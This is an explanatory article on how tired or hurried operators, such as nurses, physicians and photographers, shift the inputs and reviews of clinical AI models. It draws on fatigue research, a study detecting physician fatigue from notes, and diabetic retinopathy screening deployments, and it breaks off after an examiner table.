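# Operator Fatigue and Hurry as a Source of Distribution Shift in Deployed AI Models

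## How a tired or hurried person changes what a model receives

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. People produce much of that data by typing notes, taking images, attaching labels and writing prompts, and they do these things differently when they are tired or hurried. A model can therefore score well on data from rested, careful people and then, for part of every day, receive data from tired or hurried people.

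An emergency department might use a model to estimate, from the intake note, how likely each patient is to have a serious infection. At nine in the morning, a nurse asks a man with a fever about chills, a stiff neck and recent travel, and writes down all his answers. At five the next morning, a colleague who is ten hours into a night shift and has eleven people waiting asks a patient with the same complaint only two of those questions and writes one line. The second patient may be just as ill, but the model's estimate is lower because the note lists fewer symptoms. The hospital's records don't show that the person who wrote the note was tired.

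An *operator* is a person who produces a model's input, such as a note, an image, a label or a prompt. A *reviewer* is a person who checks, approves or overrides a model's output. The nurse is an operator and the physician who decides whether to act on the estimate is a reviewer, though in a small hospital at night one person may do both jobs. *Operator state* is how tired, hurried or busy either of them is at a given moment.

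### What kind of shift this is

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting inputs that a model's training did not cover, and distinguishes several kinds of shift. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between input and correct answer stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. In *label shift*, the mix of correct answers p(y) changes, but each answer still comes with the same sort of input, as when an outbreak triples the number of infected patients but they look the same as infected patients did before. In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but p(y|x) changes, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

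The review also lists causes of covariate shift: faults in hardware or software, conditions such as fog beyond what the designers expected, sampling that over-represents some cases, and use outside the intended setting. The list does not include operator fatigue or hurry. Its closest example is a hospital robot that moves from dealing with staff to dealing with patients. That robot meets a different group of people, whereas the same nurse at the intake desk can change a good deal between midnight and five.

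A formula helps to show why this kind of shift is easy to miss. Let s stand for operator state. The inputs that reach a model over a month are a mixture:

P(X) = Σ P(X|s) P(s)

The overall input distribution, P(X), is an average of the distributions that rested, tired, hurried and other operators produce, weighted by each group's share of the work. When developers collect test data from trained staff in a daytime study, almost none of it comes from tired operators. A hospital that is open all night has a different share of tired work, and so a different P(X).

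The problem is harder to detect if the developers instead test on a fair sample of the hospital's notes, nights included. P(X) is then the same in testing and in use, so comparing the two will show no distribution shift. But the average can hide low accuracy on tired operators' notes. If a model gets 95% of cases right from rested operators' notes and 80% from tired operators' notes, and a tenth of the notes come from tired operators, its overall score is 93.5%, which looks fine. Splitting that score by s requires a record of s, which organisations rarely keep. Hours since the start of the shift can stand in for s, but only roughly, because the patients who arrive at five in the morning also differ from those who arrive at nine.

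Tired notes are often not simply a case of covariate shift, because fatigue can change how likely a patient is to have a symptom given the same note. In an invented example, 10% of the patients at the intake desk have chills. Rested nurses record chills in 95% of the patients who have them, tired nurses record them in 70%, and nobody records chills that are not there. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have chills. Rested nurses miss 5 of these and write 905 notes that do not mention chills, so a patient with no recorded chills has them about 0.6% of the time. Tired nurses miss 30 and write 930 such notes, so the chance is about 3.2%, nearly six times as high.

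The inputs change, since the share of notes that mention chills falls from 9.5% to 7%. But the relation between note and truth also changes, which the definition of covariate shift rules out. Label shift does not fit either, because the patients are as ill as before. Concept shift comes closest, because the same input now goes with a different correct answer, though Hodge and colleagues' strict version would also require p(x) to stay the same. The classification matters in practice because a common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new inputs. This would put extra weight on notes without chills, but those training notes would still reflect what leaving out chills meant when rested nurses wrote them.

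Training on both sorts of note does not solve the problem unless the model also receives s. With four rested notes for every tired one, 1.1% of patients with no recorded chills actually have them. That is double the correct rate for rested nurses and about a third of the correct rate for tired ones.

The harm from leaving out a symptom depends on how strongly that symptom predicts serious illness. If 30% of patients with chills have a serious infection, compared with 2% of other patients, the risk for a patient with no recorded chills rises from 2.2% when nurses are rested to 2.9% when they are tired. That is much smaller than a sixfold rise. A hurried nurse who leaves out five such symptoms would do more harm.

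The right repair for a shift also depends on its cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran two alarms on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, one on the images and one on the system's outputs. A degraded camera, which needs replacing, should change the images but not the spread of the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, while a new airport, which calls for more training data, should change both. Their alarms detected the bad camera after about 15 steps on average and the new airport after about 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an older method.

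A tired nurse affects a model's input much as the degraded camera does. The patients are the same but the measurements are worse, so a break may do more good than retraining. Unlike the simulated camera, which stayed degraded, nurses tire and recover every day. The camera's alarm worked by comparing new data with old. With nurses, the old data already include their tired hours, so an alarm of this type might never go off.

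Operators also produce the labels that developers train on, and those labels can contain errors (*label noise*). Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 algorithms for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Label noise made detection clearly worse, and the size of the effect was hard to predict. Tired labellers could therefore weaken one of the tools that might have caught notes written by tired people.

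### Sleepy, worn out, overloaded or rushed

"Tired" covers several conditions that have different causes and do not vary together. The evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers imposed sleep loss, hard tasks or deadlines on volunteers and measured the effects. These experiments provide direct evidence about fatigue and hurry, but none of them involved an AI model.

The effects of sleep loss are hard to separate from those of the body clock. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012) summarizes earlier experiments showing that performance depends on how long a person has been awake, the sleep debt from previous nights and the phase of the body clock, and that these factors interact. After 24 hours awake, people do as badly on a range of measures as they do when drunk. But performance also drops during the biological night in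 people who have been awake for less than 16 hours, and it holds up fairly well in the evening in people who have been awake for more than 24.

The differences in response time can be very large. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* (2016), volunteers had to respond as fast as they could whenever a signal appeared. At the best hours, those on chronically short sleep took 297 milliseconds on average, no slower than the control group's 306. At the worst hours they took 2,614, against 571 for the controls, with a very wide spread. Someone who knew only which operators had slept badly all month would still not know at which hours their work had suffered.

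*Time on task* is how long a person has been doing the same thing without a break. It seems to do most harm when the work is dull. The classic example is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals as a long watch goes on. Its effect on demanding work is less clear. In *Mental fatigue does not affect static balance* (2023), young adults did a hard version of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They felt mentally tired afterwards but had not got worse at the task. They may have compensated by trying harder, which presumably cannot go on forever. Performance can also decline quickly. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue* (2026), Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues produced mental fatigue and slower reactions with only 16 minutes of a task adjusted to each person's ability, and their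 volunteers did not become sleepier.

Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, tried to separate workload from drowsiness in groups made up mostly of police officers, firefighters and soldiers. Forty people did easy and hard versions of three computer tasks. In a second study, 27 people did the tasks shortly before bedtime and again after two hours' sleep. The hard versions made performance worse on most measures. The short sleep made people drowsier on every task, but their scores barely changed on two tasks and mostly improved on the third, a multitasking test. That improvement is weak evidence that short sleep is harmless, because the session after sleep always came second and practice could have hidden a decline. People also reported being drowsier after the easy versions than after the hard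 ones. Too little work and too much work are both bad for an operator, but in different ways.

Hurry is different again, since it does not require any tiredness. People who decide faster make more errors, a pattern psychologists call the *speed–accuracy tradeoff*. On one of Rivas-Vidal and colleagues' tasks, where people press a key for every digit except 3, the average response time fell from 0.53 seconds in the easy version to 0.40 in the hard one, and the error rate rose from 1% to 5%. On a memory task, the same volunteers' errors rose from 1% to 7% and their responses got *slower*, from 0.63 to 0.70 seconds. (The hard versions could also run on different timings, so some of the speed-up may come from the pace of the task itself.)

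### Slower evidence and a lower bar

A standard model of quick choices, the drift-diffusion model, can produce both patterns. A person has to choose between two answers, say "blurred" and "sharp enough" for a photograph. Evidence starts at zero and builds towards the right answer at an average rate v, the *drift rate*, while random noise of size σ pushes it up and down. The person decides when the total reaches a bound: +a for the right answer, −a for the wrong one. A high bound describes a cautious person, who wants a lot of evidence before committing. From these assumptions it follows that

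error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/σ²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/σ²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The time covers only the decision and leaves out seeing the picture and moving a hand. Because a and v appear in the first formula as a product, lowering either one raises errors. In the second formula a also appears on top of a fraction and v underneath, so lowering a shortens the decision and lowering v lengthens it.

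The table shows this for illustrative values, with σ = 1. Hurry halves the bound, fatigue cuts the drift rate by 40%, and the last row mixes the two.

| Operator | Drift rate v | Bound a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 0.48 |
| Fatigued | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14.2% | 1.79 |
| Fatigued and somewhat hurried | 0.6 | 1.27 | 17.9% | 1.36 |

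The hurried person makes almost four times as many errors as the baseline in about a third of the time. The fatigued person makes three times as many and takes a third longer. If real operators behaved like this, logging how long each task took would help distinguish hurry from fatigue without asking anyone how they felt. But the last row shows that a person who is tired and also cuts corners can take exactly as long as a fresh, careful one while making nearly four times as many errors. Because of this kind of ambiguity, *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* (2023), which covers the short questionnaires that researchers send people during the day, uses the drift-diffusion model instead of interpreting response times directly.

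The table is based on the assumption that fatigue lowers v and doesn't change a. The part about v has decent support. In *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks* (2011), Ratcliff and Van Dongen fitted a single-bound version of the model to a test in which sleep-deprived people respond as soon as a signal appears, so a response can be late but not wrong. The model accounted for lapses in responding, and the rate at which evidence built up matched independent predictions of alertness. In *The effects of sleep deprivation on item and associative recognition memory* (2017), the same researchers tested recognition memory with questions such as whether a word had been on a list. These questions have two possible answers, so the full model applies. Sleep loss lowered the drift rate and had little effect on anything else.

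Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) report less clear-cut results in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*. They kept 40 volunteers awake for a night, let them sleep three hours the next night and eight the night after, and tested them every morning at ten. After the sleepless night, people were slower and made more errors, but the drift rate fell only in the harder of two choice tasks. After the three-hour night, the drift rate in that task was still low and the bound had dropped too. Partially recovered people looked both tired and hasty, roughly like the last row of the table. After eight hours' sleep, everything was back to normal.

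Each of those test blocks had only 16 trials, which is very few for estimating a drift rate and a bound, and there was no control group. Earlier findings on the bound also conflict. Schlitter and colleagues cite some work in which sleep loss made people more cautious and some in which it made them less cautious. A fall in drift rate therefore seems a safer assumption than a change in the bound.

The effects of hurry don't fit the table neatly either. *Vision for the blind* (2020) lists six studies in which telling people to be fast lowered the estimated drift rate, which in theory should not change, as if wanting less evidence also made the evidence worse. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022) instead reports lower thresholds but *higher* drift rates under time pressure, although its task was choosing rewarding options and it fitted a model related to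 this one. In both papers, hurried people settle for less evidence. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* (2018) adds that accuracy dropped under greater time pressure even on trials with similar response times. A lower threshold is enough to explain this, since in the simple model the chance of an error depends on the threshold and not on how long a particular decision takes.

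Most of these tasks are far from anything an operator does at work. One exception comes from *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood and colleagues, 2018), in which 19 pathologists and 37 students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They had either five seconds per picture or one. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell blasts from other cells, was lower under the one-second limit in every group. It fell from 2.73 to 2.50 for experienced pathologists, from 2.22 to 1.86 for less experienced ones, and from 1.45 to 1.22 for students. Only the students' drop was statistically significant, but each group of pathologists had at most ten people, so this is weak evidence that hurry doesn't affect experts. Because sensitivity ignores response times, we also can't tell from it whether the rushed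 pathologists took in worse evidence or just stopped sooner.

The choices in these experiments take a few seconds at most, whereas an intake note takes minutes. The note can be treated as a series of small choices, such as whether to ask again or whether to write something down, each with its own evidence and decision threshold. That seems reasonable, but it is an analogy that none of the experiments tested.

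### Two routes into a system

A tired or hurried nurse at the intake desk writes a less detailed note, and the model computes its estimate from that note. Fatigue and hurry also affect how people review the estimate. At five in the morning, a physician looks at an estimate of 2% and decides whether the patient can go home. A hurried physician accepts the number after a glance. A tired but conscientious physician may read the whole note and still not notice how little it contains. The physician's state doesn't change the model's output, but it does affect whether anyone catches an error.

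The same night shift can tire both the nurse and the physician, and then the two effects multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model is wrong on 5% of rested nurses' notes and 10% of tired nurses' notes, and that a rested physician misses 20% of its errors and a tired one misses 40%. The share of patients with an uncaught error rises from 1% when everyone is rested to 4% when everyone is tired, although the model's error rate and the physician's miss rate have each only doubled. A hospital that tested the model on daytime notes, and its physicians separately in the daytime, would estimate the rate at 1%.

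## Emergency physicians' notes after a run of shifts

The intake nurse was invented, but there is some evidence on how real notes change when their writers have been working hard. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan trained a model to tell whether an emergency physician wrote a note after a run of shifts or after days off. They published the results in *Nature Communications* as *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), and their preprint, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023), sets out the method in detail. The researchers had work schedules and the text of the notes, but no record of how much the physicians slept or how tired they felt, so "fatigue" in their results is an inference.

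Earlier research had mostly failed to show that tired physicians harm patients. *Shift Happens*, an article on how emergency physicians see fatigue, cites a meta-analysis that clearly linked fatigue to physicians' well-being but found too little evidence of an effect on performance or patients. Tired physicians may compensate, for instance by double-checking their work. Hsu and colleagues suspected that the measures of fatigue were too coarse, since a physician can sleep badly before the first shift of the week or feel fine after the fifth.

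### Busy weeks and quiet weeks

The data cover 129,228 emergency visits between 2010 and 2012, with 60 physicians working 11,592 shifts. (TechTarget's *Machine learning unlocks insights into physician fatigue* names the hospital system as Mass General Brigham.) For each shift, the researchers counted the days the physician had worked in the seven days ending that day. They classed workload as high if the physician had worked at least four earlier days plus the current one (14.8% of the sample), and low if the shift was the physician's first in seven days (19%). They trained the model only on these two extremes.

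The comparison is valid only if busy and rested physicians see the same kinds of patients. A hospital might give easier shifts to people at the end of a long run, or tired physicians might pick simpler cases. The notes would then differ because the patients did. The researchers found no significant differences in the patients' age, sex or race. Of 154 presenting complaints, such as chest pain or a fall, 10 differed significantly in frequency, and chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Patients were therefore close to randomly assigned on everything the researchers could measure.

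They then reduced each note to a set of numbers: its length, its reading grade, the share of its words in categories such as medical terms or pronouns, and its predictability. For predictability they took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained it further on the hospital's notes and computed each note's *perplexity*:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) · log₂ p(note))

N is the number of words or word fragments in the note, and p(note) is the probability the language model assigns to the whole text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about each next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Formulaic notes have low perplexity.

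A logistic regression combined these features by multiplying each one by a weight, adding the results and converting the total into a probability that the physician had a high workload. The table lists some of the preprint's features, with each one's correlation with high workload and its weight in the regression.

| Feature of the note | Correlation with high workload | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (log) | −0.092 | −0.271 |
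| Insight words ("think", "believe") | −0.090 | −0.125 |
| Certainty words ("clear", "never") | +0.075 | +0.158 |
| First-person singular pronouns | −0.070 | −0.143 |
| Reading grade | −0.050 | −0.011 |
| Anger words ("assault", "threat") | +0.025 | +0.072 |
| Length | −0.014 | −0.050 |

After a run of shifts, physicians wrote more predictable notes, with fewer phrases like "I think" and more words like "clear". Hsu and colleagues suggest that a note whose words could be guessed from other patients' notes may contain less about this patient. That is plausible, but a stock phrase can also record an ordinary finding efficiently, and nobody checked the notes against what the patients had said.

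The physicians' notes averaged 328 words and were barely shorter after a run of shifts, so the nurse who wrote one line at five in the morning does not represent them well. The differences are also slight, with even the largest correlation, 0.092, accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

### What an AUC of 60% means

The model reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 60.1% on notes it had not seen. This means that, given one random note from each group, the model scores the busy physician's note higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the centres of the curves are only about 0.36 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap heavily.

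The result still matters for distribution shift. If busy and rested physicians produced notes with the same distribution, no classifier could reliably beat 50%. A model given only the patient's complaint scored exactly 50.0%, because the researchers had matched the two groups on complaints. So the text differs in some other way, though a classifier that scores 60% can't reliably show whether a particular physician is tired.

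Part of the 60% AUC may also come from who wrote the note. The training and test sets contain different patients, but all 60 physicians appear in both. If one physician often works long runs and also tends to write "clearly", the model can use that habit without learning anything about fatigue. Hsu and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate regression that compares notes by the same physician. Higher scores still went with more days worked, but the difference was small. An AUC of 60% implies that the scores, which are probabilities, have a standard deviation of roughly 0.09, so a rise of one standard deviation goes with about 0.04 extra days.

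The researchers also compared the scores with three signs of fatigue that they had not used in training:

- Patients who arrived between 1:00 and 5:59 in the morning, when only the overnight physician takes new cases, had notes with higher scores.
- Scores were higher when a physician's shifts had started at more varied times over the past week.
- Scores rose with the number of patients the physician had already seen on the shift.

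All three associations were statistically significant but small. Overnight notes scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher than the rest, and an increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 0.1 more patients already seen.

The overnight result may partly reflect differences between night and day patients. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), nurses' night notes in a public set of hospital records were about a third longer than day notes, and 25% of them described an acute change in the patient, compared with 8% of day notes. These notes show how much the patient's condition can affect a night note, although they weren't written by emergency physicians. The count of patients already seen is less affected by this problem because that regression controls for the time of day,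 but it could reflect hurry as well as tiredness.

### When a wrong answer may be right

Hsu and colleagues argue that the score is useful as a measure of fatigue even though it predicts workload so poorly. Suppose a physician returns from six days off after a night awake with a sick child. Her notes look like those written at the end of a long run of shifts, so the model labels her as busy. The label is wrong about her workload, but it correctly reflects her fatigue.

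The preprint gives a short proof of this in a simple case. Let Y be workload and Δ everything else that makes a physician more or less tired, so that true fatigue is Y + Δ. If a feature of the text depends only on true fatigue, then a regression trained to predict Y from that feature gives

Ŷ = k(Y + Δ), where k = var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(Δ))

The prediction is a shrunken copy of true fatigue, even though the researchers only ever trained it on workload.

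But notes also depend on patients. If X is the patient's effect on the same feature, the prediction becomes k′(Y + Δ + X), with var(X) added to the denominator. The preprint drops X because patients do not vary with workload. That reason is not enough, because Δ does not vary with workload either, and the preprint keeps it. The score therefore captures the effect of an ordinary patient for the same reason it captures the effect of a bad night's sleep.

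In an invented example, workload contributes 1 unit of variance to the score, other causes of tiredness contribute 4, and patients contribute 5. The score then correlates at 0.71 with true fatigue, while workload alone correlates at only 0.45. The score is the better measure, as the paper claims, but half of its variation comes from patients. The real model uses many features and takes the complaint into account, so it can avoid some of this patient influence, but probably not all.

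The preprint's results on race suggest that the fatigue score depends on who the patient is as well as on how tired the physician is. Workload was unrelated to patients' race, but notes about Black and Hispanic patients had higher fatigue scores than notes about white patients. The gap was twice the overnight difference for Black patients and nearly four times the overnight difference for Hispanic patients. Hsu and colleagues suggested that physicians may engage less with these patients. The patients' cases or histories might also have called for different words. The preprint's conclusion mentioned "disparity between races", but the phrase does not appear in the published conclusion as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI spots physician fatigue in clinical notes*.

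### Tests for heart attack

The study's main claim about patients concerns tests for heart attack, which are expensive and sometimes invasive. Emergency physicians order many that find nothing. The *yield* is the share of tests that find a heart attack. A low yield suggests that physicians are testing people who don't need it, but it doesn't measure how many heart attacks they miss by not testing.

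In the published version, yield was 19% lower in relative terms for each standard deviation of predicted fatigue, compared with 17.9% lower in the preprint. The preprint's figure is equivalent to a fall of about 2.5 percentage points from a yield of around 14%, if the score's standard deviation is about 0.09. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 1,017 tested patients. The preprint's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 35%.

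The number of days worked had no significant effect on yield. Hsu and colleagues interpret this to mean that days worked is too crude a measure. But patients were nearly randomly assigned in this comparison, so it is the better test of cause and effect. It too is imprecise, so it doesn't show that workload is harmless. The data are compatible with yield falling by as much as 2.4 percentage points for every extra day worked, or rising by as much as 1.1.

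Scores weren't randomly assigned, so differences between patients could explain the link between score and yield. For example, a patient might have vague chest pain and an unremarkable history. The physician writes a standard note and orders a test to be safe, and the test is negative. The patient's case explains both the predictable note and the negative test, and the physician may be wide awake. The preprint's regressions control for age, sex, race, complaint, physician and time, but "chest pain" covers everything from a pulled muscle to an obvious heart attack. An estimate of each patient's risk, based on information available before the physician wrote anything, would be a much better control.

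Difficult cases could also cause the fatigue. In *Association of Electronic Health Record Use With Physician Fatigue and Efficiency*, 25 physicians worked through simulated cases while researchers measured their fatigue physiologically. Four showed fatigue when looking up a patient's weight, and 15 did when dealing with a lab value that might be spurious. This supports Hsu and colleagues' view that fatigue varies from one patient to the next. It also means that even a perfectly accurate fatigue score could partly reflect how hard the case was.

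There is fairly good evidence that a run of shifts slightly changes physicians' notes, but much weaker evidence that tiredness makes physicians choose worse tests, even though the result about tests got most of the attention.

### Notes written by language models

Language models are trained to predict the next word, so Hsu and colleagues asked whether model-written notes would resemble those of tired physicians. In the preprint's abstract, predicted fatigue is 17% higher in model-written notes than in physicians' notes. The figure is 74% in both the preprint's main text and the published journal abstract.

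The preprint's "74% higher" probably comes from subtracting two figures in an appendix, so it doesn't mean 1.74 times as high. For 1,471 notes, the researchers had their further-trained GPT-2 write the section on the history of the patient's illness. The generated histories scored 8% above the mean and the physicians' own scored 66% below it, a difference of 74 points.

These figures can't be percentages of the mean score either. The mean is a probability of around 0.55, and with a different setting GPT-2's histories scored 189% above it, which would be a probability of 1.6. The figures are most likely hundredths of a standard deviation, which makes the gap 0.74 standard deviations. As a probability, that is about 0.07, or roughly 15% of the physicians' score. This is close to 17%, so the preprint's two numbers may describe the same gap on different scales, but this is a guess.

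The experiment is also circular because the researchers used GPT-2 both to write the histories and to measure their predictability, and a model's own writing will naturally score as predictable. The score also depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose words. Its histories scored 189% when it always chose the most likely next word, but 8% when it drew words at random in proportion to their probability. That change moved the score more than replacing the physician with GPT-2 did. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* says the researchers tested "popular AI language models", but the published figure matches the GPT-2 experiment exactly. The figure is weak evidence about the systems that hospitals use now.

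Some other evidence suggests that models write with too much certainty, as the physicians in the study did after a run of shifts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed, across 62,811 note sections. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges such as "likely" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. The difference is modest, and some of it may come from the reworded passages being longer.

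A note that scores as tired may still be a good note. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard, changing 31.5% of the text in model-written summaries and 44.8% in summaries by other physicians. A predictable summary that contains the right facts may be what the next reader wants.

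### Models that read tired notes

Hsu and colleagues showed that physicians' notes change with their workload, but did not test whether a clinical model makes more mistakes on the changed notes. No published study seems to have compared a clinical model's accuracy on notes from tired and rested physicians. The closest experiments altered notes deliberately, and their results suggest that missing facts matter more than bland wording.

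Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries into the records of 300 hospital patients and had seven language models write an account of each stay. The accounts were slightly worse than those written from records with the same amount of text copied from human notes. When AI summaries made up half the record, one model's accuracy rating was about 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied text. But having an AI reword the copied notes while keeping their content had no detectable effect. If tired physicians' notes affect models in the same way, stock phrases should do no harm as long as the notes describe every relevant finding.

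Losing detail from notes harms performance on some tasks. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small language models rewrite millions of hospital notes, which shortened them and dropped some facts. Models trained and tested on the rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as models that used the originals. They did worse at choosing among some 8,000 diagnosis codes, with a 4–10% drop in F1, a score that combines missed codes and wrongly assigned ones. Because the training and test notes were rewritten in the same way, the drop reflects only the effect of lost information. A model trained on full notes and then given less detailed ones could do worse.

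Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed one type of information at a time from written cases and asked Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the symptoms and by 19.8 without the laboratory results. A tired physician would rarely leave out every symptom, so the drop from an ordinary note written while tired is probably smaller than 7.2 points. Laboratory results usually reach the record without anyone typing them, so a model that can read them directly depends somewhat less on how complete the note is.

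The missing comparison would not need a very large dataset. Suppose a model is right on 90% of notes from rested physicians and 88% of notes from busy ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 3,800 notes per group, or somewhat more because notes by the same physician resemble each other. Hsu and colleagues' test set had nearly 5,900 in each. Researchers should group the notes by work schedule rather than fatigue score, since the score also varies with the patient.

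Choosing the correct answers would be harder. If the model predicts confirmed heart attacks, fatigue can affect both the physician's note and whether the physician orders the test that confirms the heart attack. A better target would be something the physician can't influence, such as the result of a blood test that every patient with the complaint has on arrival.

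## Eye photographs and ultrasound scans taken in busy clinics

Blur is visible in a photograph, whereas a note that omits a symptom looks the same as a note about a patient who never had it. Some image models therefore come with a quality check that rejects poor images before the model analyzes them. But each rejection makes more work for staff who may already have been short of time.

Research on eye photographs and thyroid ultrasound shows that a model's results vary with the person who takes the image and with conditions in the clinic. None of the main studies measured how tired the operators were, and only one timed their work, so this research is not evidence that fatigue contributes to the variation.

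### What the operator controls

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. To screen for it, a nurse or technician photographs the retina through the pupil. A narrow pupil lets less light through, so the picture comes out dark. Pupils widen in a dark room and shrink after a flash, so an operator who waits a little between pictures gets a better second one. Poor focus blurs the tiny bleeds that are among the first signs of the disease.

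The operator can do much less about an older patient's narrow pupils or cataract. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) measured the pupils of 141 patients at a German diabetes hospital that did not use pupil-widening drops. IDx-DR gave a diagnosis for only 32% of the patients with pupils under 3 mm.

An ultrasound operator chooses the view during the examination. Many models that analyse thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland at the front of the neck, use one still picture of a single slice through the nodule. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, list the choice of view, the pressure on the probe, the focus and the selected region as factors that can change the model's input. Pressure can flatten soft tissue, for example, which matters because doctors treat a nodule that is taller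 than it is wide as suspicious.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

The best-known account of these problems comes from Google's first test of a retinopathy model in working clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

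Under the existing system, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt able to detect disease but not to judge its severity. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message, but replies still usually took days. The model was expected to give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

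In the clinics, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses, especially when they could see no disease in the picture, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. One nurse described patients who had waited since six in the morning while the clinic saw only ten people in two hours.

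Hurry probably caused some of the refusals, but a dim room produces dark pictures even when the nurse takes her time. Observation and interviews can identify time pressure as a likely cause, but they can't show how many refusals it accounts for. The nurse who had ten patients in two hours was also working far more slowly than dozens an hour, because the connection delayed her. If she later rushed to clear the queue and took worse pictures as a result, the AI system would have helped cause the hurry.

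At first, the clinic automatically referred every patient whose image the model refused. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed this rule during the study so that eye specialists reviewed refused images alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients a journey but used more of the specialists' time, which the model was supposed to save.

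Later results were better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system prospectively at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The review *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, and that staff could refer patients during the same visit. Google Research now describes screening partnerships in which patients get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes.

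Accuracy does not measure how many patients a system turns away. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (2023) reviewed 31 tests of identifiable AI systems on outside data. Most of the tests excluded ungradable images, and in the rest, the models rejected more images than human graders did. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that AI screening makes patients more likely to attend their next appointment, but the underlying studies lacked data on ungradable images, so the reviewers could not tell how many patients had dropped out.

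### IDx-DR results by examiner

Hunfeld and colleagues tested IDx-DR, the first deep-learning system to win US approval for detecting diabetic retinopathy without a doctor, on 875 hospital patients in 2020 and 2021. An examiner tried to take four pictures of each patient's eyes. To imitate a busy practice, the researchers did not let examiners try again if the system rejected the pictures. IDx-DR produced a diagnosis for 555 patients (63.4%). It rejected the pictures of 228, and examiners could not get pictures of the other 92.

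Excluding the patients IDx-DR did not grade raised the headline result considerably. Its grade exactly matched an eye specialist's examination in 54.2% of the patients it graded, but in only 34.2% of all the patients a specialist examined. The excluded patients were also older and often sicker. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no usable set of pictures, compared with 10.5% of patients overall.

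Three of the four examiners saw enough patients to compare.

| Examiner | Patients | Refused by IDx-DR | No image | No diagnosis, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 474 | 125 (26.4%) | 75 (15.8%) | 200 (42.2%) |
| Nurse 2 | 212 | 50 (23.6%) | 7 (3.3%) | 57 (26.9%) |
| Medical student | 86 | 25 (29.1%) | 0 (0%) | 25 (29.1%) |

(The paper prints the student's refusal rate as 26.1%, but 25 out of 86 is 29.1%, and only the higher figure fits the average that the paper reports across examiners.)

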